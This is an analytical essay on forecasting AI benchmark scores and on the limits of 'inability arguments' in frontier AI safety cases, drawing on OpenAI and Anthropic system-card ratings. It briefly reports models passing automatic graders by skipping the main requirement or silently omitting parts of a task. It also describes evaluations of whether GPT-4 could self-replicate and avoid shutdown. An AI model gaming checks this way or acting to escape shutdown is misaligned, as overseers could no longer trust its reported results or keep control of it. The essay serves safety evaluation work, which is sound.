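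Ruan and colleagues use a new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict its score on a harder one. This is useful once a model exists, but it doesn't predict when a better one will arrive. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The curves predicted performance well on tasks that other researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers.

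The paper also closely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from that of weaker models. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-4's scores already existed and the researchers held out only one or two models on each agent benchmark.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale as the ability of each model:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

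Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A benchmark whose tasks are similarly hard has a steep slope. This is the item response curve with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. The estimated abilities were 1.40 for Claude 2, 1.77 for GPT-4o, 2.28 for o1 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The best models' ability had grown by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67.

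### A worked example

Suppose a new benchmark has 300 problems and GPT-4o solves six of them, or 2%. What will GPT-5 score?

A score of 2% is −3.89 on the logit scale. GPT-5's ability is 0.88 higher than GPT-4o's, so with a slope of 3 its score is 3 × 0.88 = 2.64 logits higher, which is −1.25 logits, or 22%. With a slope of 5, its score is 62%.

| Model | Ability | Problems solved if the slope is 3 | Problems solved if the slope is 5 |
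| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 2 (0.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 6 (2%) | 6 (2%) |
| o1 | 2.28 | 26 (9%) | 62 (21%) |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 67 (22%) | 187 (62%) |

A forecaster who has tested only Claude 2 and GPT-4o has to choose between the two slopes based on a single problem, which Claude 2 might have got right or wrong by luck. The choice is easy once o1 has also been tested. The slopes are illustrative but realistic. FrontierMath's would be about 4, given scores of 1% for GPT-4o and 25% for GPT-5.

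Ho and colleagues describe a related problem in their results. Most scores on the newest benchmarks sit on the flat part of the curve, which they think made their difficulty estimates for those benchmarks too high. A forecast based on such an estimate would be too low.

### The forecast for SWE-bench Verified

The clearest test of the whole method is *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025). The paper measures ability by a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It fits a straight line from release date to Elo and an S-shaped curve from Elo to benchmark score.

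The forecasting method was first tested on past results by fitting it to older models and predicting newer models' scores on six benchmarks. Its typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predictions based directly on release date. Predictions based on an ability measure built from benchmark scores had a slightly lower error, 8.2 points, but many leading models lacked the scores needed to calculate it.

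They then made two sets of forecasts for January 2026. One assumed the same simple harness for every model. The other also used the best results on public leaderboards, whatever the harness.

| Test | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best public harnesses | Result at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | | 1.13 |

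For SWE-bench Verified, the higher forecast was six points too high. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that the best score would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026. The forecast was made more than a year ahead and was off by a month, which is impressive, but it involved some luck, since the best reported score was still 80.9% in February.

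The other two forecasts were too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, but models reached it about a year earlier. Their 95% range, August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date but was too wide to plan around. They had RE-Bench scores for only eight models.

### Reasoning models and better harnesses

Nearly all the models behind these forecasts predated reasoning models, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that the new training method might make progress faster than they predicted. Ho and colleagues later found that extending the ability trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated models' ability over the following year. Every model that set a new high in ability after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

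A small error in forecasting ability can still mean a large error in forecasting a benchmark score. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend whose growth rate could change once, and estimated a rate of about 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. At the slower rate, going from GPT-4o's ability to GPT-5's would have taken two and a half years, but OpenAI did it in 15 months. On the 300-problem test with a slope of 5, someone using the slower rate would have predicted a score of 16% for August 2025, when GPT-5 would have scored 62%.

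Reasoning training may not explain all of the acceleration, because its estimated start came several months before the first reasoning models. It is also uncertain whether there was an acceleration, since the method Ho and colleagues used detected one in 38% of simulations that had none.

Harnesses cause a different kind of error. A model's ability number stays the same when someone builds better software around it, even if its benchmark score rises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. Their forecast for reaching 90% was March 2026 or January 2028, depending on the harness. Ho and colleagues left out runs with specialised SWE-bench harnesses, which makes the models' abilities easier to compare but leaves this source of progress out of the forecast.

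A single measure of general ability also doesn't capture specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. If a developer trains a model heavily for one kind of task, its score on that task can rise before its average across tasks does.

### Whether the models beat intuition

Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecasts and the survey's forecasts were about equally accurate on the three benchmarks that both covered. The statistical forecasts were closer by one point on SWE-bench Verified and by four on Cybench, but they had the advantage of being made a little later. On RE-Bench, the survey's median of 1.1 was nearly right, while the statistical forecast of 0.73 was far too low.

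The better argument for the statistical method is that its forecasts are more stable. A single announcement moved the survey's median for FrontierMath from roughly 11% to roughly 50%, while an ability estimate based on dozens of benchmarks changes much less when one result comes in. Anyone can also check which assumption produced the statistical forecast.

Cotra used this method to forecast scores for 2026. Epoch publishes a rescaled version of the ability number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score on it was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra predicted 169 for the end of 2026. On the fitted curve, 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, which Cotra lowered to about 80% because progress tends to slow near the top. The best score on those tiers at the time was 40.7%, and few people would have guessed by intuition that it would double. In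 June, Manifold's traders put a 99% chance on a score of at least 80%.

That forecast could only come true with the corrected answer key, since 80% was well above the estimated ceiling of about 57% under the old key. In the same set of predictions, Cotra used past growth to estimate that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks 24 hours long half the time. That estimate was too cautious, and a follow-up published within months was titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

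The main argument against the method is that its successes came after scores had risen from near zero. When Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts, the best systems already solved more than 60% of SWE-bench Verified and at least 35% of Cybench. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weak models that scored barely above guessing, but stronger models had already shown that the tasks were feasible. None of the three papers registered a forecast for a benchmark on which the best score was still near zero. Other people made such forecasts for FrontierMath before o3, and most of those forecasts were too low.

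This seems the stronger of the two cases, but it counts against precise forecasts more than against rough ones. In the worked example, a forecaster with only the two near-zero scores couldn't have told whether GPT-5 would score 22% or 62%, but either figure would have been a reason not to expect another 2%.

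## What inability arguments would have concluded

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model could do, including after users have built better tools around it. It doesn't need to forecast how good the next model will be. Two papers from 2024 explain how to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and both require much more than a low score.

### What the published versions require

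In the version by Clymer and colleagues, a red team, meaning testers who play the attackers, looks for ways that users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. The developer then has to defend several claims:

1. The red team is about as good at finding these strategies as real attackers would be.
2. A model that fails the red team's proxy tasks couldn't carry out the strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
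4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities the model has.
5. The model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even if people modify it.

The paper's sample proxy tasks are fairly easy. They include setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and correctly answering more than half of a set of questions related to bioweapon development. Easy proxies make the argument safer because a model will probably pass them before it becomes dangerous.

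Clymer and colleagues think the fourth claim needs more research. Fine-tuning can miss an ability if, for example, the model could do the task by a method that the training examples don't show. This may have happened on SWE-bench. SWE-Llama had learned from finished patches, while the method that later worked for GPT-4 Turbo was to explore the project and run code. But on ARC-AGI-1, fine-tuning let the ARChitects' small model solve more than half of the private puzzles. A developer who insisted on fine-tuning first would probably have found the hidden ability on the puzzles but missed it on the software tasks.

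Goemans and colleagues develop the argument for cyberattacks. They start from a scenario with an attacker, a method and a target, such as someone without technical expertise who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tests the easiest scenarios, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.

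To set the threshold, evaluators measure how well non-experts and the next tier up, "cybersecurity apprentices", do on the exercises without the model. The developer then has to show that a non-expert with the model still can't perform as well as an apprentice. The threshold therefore represents a level of human skill, unlike a round number such as 30%.

The developer also has to show that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. In the strictest version, the testers keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the avoidable failures are gone and more work brings little benefit. They also watch public leaderboards for new techniques, and Goemans and colleagues suggest five, including SWE-bench. Anyone following this advice in spring 2024 would have seen the results for Devin and SWE-agent as soon as they came out.

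Goemans and colleagues allow less effort when the attacker is unsophisticated. This seems risky because an unsophisticated attacker can download a good harness once researchers publish it.

Both papers recommend a safety margin and continued checking. Clymer and colleagues would measure the margin by testing the model on parts of the dangerous task and on easier versions of it. They would have auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermined the argument. Goemans and colleagues want conservative thresholds, a written procedure for revising the argument, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They admit that a developer can't recall a model whose weights are public, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

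Even a careful argument of this kind leaves a lot of doubt. If Clymer's five claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. A false claim doesn't mean there will be a catastrophe, but Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities to the claims.

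*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments at first and will need other kinds of argument once models cross the thresholds.

### Three claims a low score might support

Someone who says "it scored 2%, so it can't do this" could mean any of these:

- Claim A: this model fails in this harness.
- Claim B: this model would fail even with the best elicitation that anyone finds while it is in use.
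- Claim C: the models of the next year will fail too.

The table applies inability arguments to the low scores from earlier sections. "Fails" means the score stays near zero, at about 5% or less.

| Low score | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench: GPT-4 Turbo with retrieved files, 1.31% | True | False by spring 2024: 12.47% in SWE-agent | False by August 2024: GPT-4o solved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified |
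| ARC-AGI-1: GPT-4o answering directly, 5%, 2024 | Probably true | False by June 2024: about 50% of a public sample with Greenblatt's search | False by December 2024: o3 preview, 75.7% |
| FrontierMath: every model at launch, under 2%, November 2024 | True | No known counterexample | False by December 2024 in OpenAI's test (25.2%) and by April 2025 in Epoch AI's (about 10%) |
| ARC-AGI-3: GPT-5.5, 0.43%, May 2026 | True | No published test | False by July 2026: Claude Opus 5, 30.2% |

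Claim A is well supported, even allowing for faulty items. Without the faulty items, the best models at FrontierMath's launch would probably still have scored under 4%. The least certain entry is GPT-4o's 5% on ARC-AGI-1. The model solved five of 100 puzzles, so its true rate could be as high as 11%, and it scored 9% on the public puzzles.

Claim B was badly wrong on the first two tests, because better software around the model raised its score more than eightfold on each without retraining. Greenblatt's project cost about $40,000, which many attackers could afford, and produced its result about a month after GPT-4o came out.

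On FrontierMath, claim B may have been true before o3. The two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment gained little from very high token limits, which suggests that more compute would have done little for the even older models tested at the benchmark's launch. But nobody seems to have tried as hard to raise those models' FrontierMath scores as Greenblatt did to raise GPT-4o's score on ARC-AGI, so the lack of a counterexample is only weak evidence for claim B.

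Claim C fails in every row largely because only tests whose scores soon rose qualified as cases. The four failures are therefore no evidence of how often next year's models stay near zero on a typical hard test. The results for claim B are a little more informative, because a test could qualify, as FrontierMath did, even if no existing model gained from a better harness. But that evidence is also limited, because researchers worked unusually hard on these famous tests.

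### OpenAI's autonomy ratings

The arguments in the table are hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic used several tests for each real decision, and by 2024 the SWE-bench scores involved were well above zero.

In 2023, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit unrelated to ARC-AGI, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The testers gave GPT-4 a simple loop for running code and delegating work to copies of itself, and found the model ineffective at these tasks. They hadn't been able to fine-tune it or test the final version, and OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both. The tests supported claim A, and OpenAI was careful not to treat them as support for claim B.

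The *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), OpenAI's safety report for the model, rated GPT-4o's autonomy risk as Low on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. The main tests included building a server that resold access to OpenAI's models and setting up an open-source language model on a rented machine. GPT-4o completed none of them in 100 trials. In most trials it managed some of the steps, such as creating login keys or connecting to a remote machine, but it lost a lot of time to simple mistakes. A few attempts passed the automatic grader, but staff checked them and found that the model had skipped the main requirement.

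Zero successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. OpenAI also relied on other results. GPT-4o failed all ten trials of machine-learning tasks written by METR, and it did not do significantly better than GPT-4 on the 86 tasks in METR's own tests. It solved 19% of SWE-bench with the best public harnesses and additional training available at the time. The LessWrong post *GPT-4o system card* found it unclear whether a much stronger harness was possible in the autonomy tests.

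The table shows the ratings over the next eight months, along with results on a test in which models try to reproduce pull requests by OpenAI engineers.

| Date | Model | Autonomy rating | SWE-bench | OpenAI pull requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low | 19% (original version) | |
| December 2024 | o1 | Low | 40.9% (Verified, in Agentless) | |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Medium | 39% in Agentless, 61% with internal tools | 0% |
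| February 2025 | Deep Research | Medium | 68% | 30 points above o1 |
| April 2025 | o3 | Below High | 71% (version without refusal training) | 44% |

OpenAI raised the rating to Medium for o3-mini because of its SWE-bench performance, which seems to have depended on the harness. In Agentless, the harness used for o1, o3-mini did slightly worse than o1 had. With internal tools for editing files and debugging, a slightly different version of o3-mini solved 61% of the tasks. If OpenAI had tested o3-mini only in Agentless, it would presumably have rated the model Low, like o1. OpenAI (2024) had already said in o1's system card that better harnesses, more test-time compute or fine-tuning would probably raise that model's score.

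If Low was the wrong rating for o1, the mistake didn't affect its release. Under the rules OpenAI published with GPT-4o's ratings, the company could release any model rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place. Only a rating of High or above would have blocked release.

The pull-request test was part of the evidence on that question. The model gets a description of an employee's change and the code as it was before that change, and hidden tests check the result. o3-mini scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that the model was confused about its tools, because it kept calling a command-line tool that didn't exist, even after repeated corrections. Yet OpenAI cited poor results on realistic research tasks, including this one, as its reason for not rating the model High. Because the 0% score may come from trouble with tools, it supports only claim A.

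Scores on the test then rose quickly. OpenAI reported in February that Deep Research had scored 30 points higher than o1, so it scored at least 30%. In April, OpenAI reported 44% for o3 and 39% for o4-mini. Better grading can't explain the jump from zero, because OpenAI had fixed a grading fault before testing o3-mini, and it estimated that the fault had lowered older models' scores by only one to five points.

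OpenAI's decision not to rate o3-mini High looks sounder than the 0% score. OpenAI didn't give even o3 a High rating, because it judged that the model still did poorly on realistic and open-ended work.

GPT-4o's zero on the main autonomy tasks lasted longer than the zero on pull requests. In December and January, o1 and o3-mini did well on many of the subtasks, including finding an access key and creating a Bitcoin wallet, but OpenAI didn't count either model as passing any main task. On two of the main tasks, attempts that passed the automatic grader had silently left out major parts, for example by using an easier language model than the one requested. So claim C was true on this test for at least five months, during which OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Success on subtasks therefore doesn't always mean that success on the whole task is imminent.

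### Anthropic's hard subset of SWE-bench

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a threshold based on 42 SWE-bench Verified tasks that reviewers expected to take a software engineer more than an hour. A model would cross it by solving more than half of the tasks, averaged over ten runs. The test was meant to assess whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Anthropic treated that ability as a checkpoint and aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached it.

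| Model, May 2025 | Tasks solved, out of 42 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | more than 21 | more than 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 | 37% |

Anthropic concluded that both models were below the threshold, and described Claude Opus 4's result as a modest improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But both models crossed the threshold on the other checkpoint test, which asks for an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. That threshold was success in 20% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 (33%). Anthropic declared the test saturated and stopped using it to rule out the ability.

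Anthropic relied mainly on its own research tasks and a staff survey to assess a higher threshold, whether a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. None of the four researchers surveyed thought Claude Opus 4 could do a junior researcher's whole job. On one set of research tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.440, against a threshold of 0.6. Anthropic suspected that the newer model did worse partly because the prompts had been tuned for the older one. If so, Claude Opus 4 was closer to the threshold than its score suggested, but even matching the older model's score would have left it well short of 0.6.

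Claude Opus 5 solved 96.0% of SWE-bench Verified in July 2026, so it failed about 20 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 20 were among the 42 hard ones, it solved 22 of those, just over half. Some Claude model therefore crossed the SWE-bench threshold within 14 months, assuming the two tests ran under similar conditions. This doesn't make Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4 wrong, because Anthropic hadn't claimed anything about later models.

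The margin may have been smaller than it seemed even in May 2025. OpenAI later judged 82 of the 500 Verified tasks faulty. At the same rate, about seven of the 42 would be faulty, and if those were impossible, Claude Opus 4 had solved 47% of the remaining 35. Faulty tasks could be more common among the 42, since hard tasks and broken ones both tend to go unsolved. But Anthropic says it selected valid tasks, so it may have excluded some of the faulty ones.

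Anthropic handled the risk from biological weapons differently. It hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it couldn't clearly rule it out, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is a sensible response to an inconclusive inability argument because the developer has the burden of proving the model safe.

### From the proxy to the danger

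Faulty items and weak harnesses usually lower scores. They make a capable model look incapable, which is the dangerous mistake for a safety argument. On the original FrontierMath, for example, faulty problems may have capped scores at about 58%. If so, a developer who had promised to add safeguards once a model passed 60% would never have had to add them, even for a model that could solve every sound problem.

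Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel commercial pressure to pick tasks the model does badly on, and suggest having outsiders check the selection.

Contamination and overly lenient tests raise scores, so they are more likely to lead to unnecessary precautions. They can also strengthen an inability argument, because failing a test is stronger evidence of inability if the model was trained on the answers.

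Scores have also risen from near zero on tests much more directly related to real danger. In 2024, GPT-4o had 10 attempts at each of 172 capture-the-flag exercises. It solved 19% of the high-school exercises, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk Low. Eight months later, o3 had 12 attempts at each exercise and solved 89%, 68% and 59% of the three levels, respectively. OpenAI had changed the set of exercises, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 59% on the professional ones.

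Even so, OpenAI didn't rate o3 High on cybersecurity. One reason was a more realistic test, in which the model had to break into the simulated network of a small online shop. It started with access to one machine and had to find a password on another, get into the web server and steal data from cloud storage. OpenAI tested the model without help, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution code.

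No model finished the attack without help or with only the plan, but o3 and o4-mini usually succeeded with the partial code. The plan did get them further than no help. A safety team can learn much more from these assisted runs than from a score of zero, because they show how much help the model still needs. OpenAI expected later models to do better and had begun building harder tests.

Someone who used only the exercises might have called o3 dangerous, while someone who used only the unassisted test on the shop network might have thought it had made no progress since GPT-4o. Proxy scores prove neither danger nor safety, but wrongly inferring danger from a high score usually does less harm than wrongly inferring safety from a low one.

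### How wide a margin has to be

Suppose a developer in late 2023 had used SWE-bench as a proxy for a dangerous capability and planned to release GPT-4 Turbo because its score, 1.31%, was below a threshold. The table shows how the model's score with SWE-agent would have compared with two possible thresholds.

| | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margin above 1.31%, in points | 8.7 | 28.7 |
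| Margin in logits | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| After SWE-agent raised the score to 12.47% | Crossed | 17.5 points left |

SWE-agent raised the score by 2.4 logits without any change to the model. That was enough to cross the 10% threshold, which would have seemed cautious because it was more than seven times the model's earlier score. The new score was still well below the 30% threshold.

That conclusion would probably also have held with the best harness of that summer. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4's score rose from 2.67% with retrieved files to 28.3% in CodeR, a gain of about 2.7 logits. The same gain on the full set would have raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 1.31% to about 16%.

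But if the developer had meant 30% of tasks with fair tests, GPT-4 Turbo might have exceeded even this threshold. GPT-4o's score doubled between the full set and Verified, and doubling GPT-4 Turbo's 16% would give 32%. This estimate is rough, because Verified may also be somewhat easier in other ways.

These figures suggest a margin of three logits as a rule of thumb. Better elicitation raised the scores of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o by 2.4 to 2.7 logits on these tests, so that margin would have covered all three. For a model that scores 2%, it means a threshold of at least 29%. However, the examples are hand-picked, and larger gains are possible. On ARC-AGI-3, preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves raised its score at maximum effort from 62.7% to 98.6%, or 3.7 logits, though the logit scale fits this benchmark only loosely. A gain of that size would take a model from 2% to about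 46%.

Testing easier versions of the task, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, wouldn't necessarily have given a better estimate of the margin. On SWE-bench, Claude 3 Opus's score when shown the relevant code was a good estimate of its later score in SWE-agent. But GPT-4 stayed near zero even with this help, which would have suggested a comfortable margin. GPT-4 may have mainly needed to run its code and fix its mistakes, and showing it the relevant code wouldn't have helped with that.

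### How much the defence covers

Developers can answer that an inability argument covers one model, combines several tests and is renewed for every new model. If so, the failure of claim C doesn't matter, because nobody relied on it. This is a good answer for successor models. When OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low on autonomy, it made no promise about o3, and it tested o3 before releasing it. The system cards also show developers raising ratings and retiring saturated tests.

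The answer doesn't cover claim B, which is part of the argument for the original model. Clymer and colleagues specifically worry that better scaffolding could appear while the model is in use.

Combining tests helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If the errors all come from the same faulty harness, the chance is still 20%. Trouble with tool calls like o3-mini's could lower the score on every test that uses tools. Another test in the same harness is therefore less useful than testing by an outside group with its own harness, such as METR, or a test that doesn't involve tools, such as Anthropic's survey of researchers who had used the model.

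SWE-agent and Greenblatt's search each made an existing model much more capable at a task, months or weeks after the model's release. A developer that renewed its inability argument by retesting only when it had a new model would have missed both gains.
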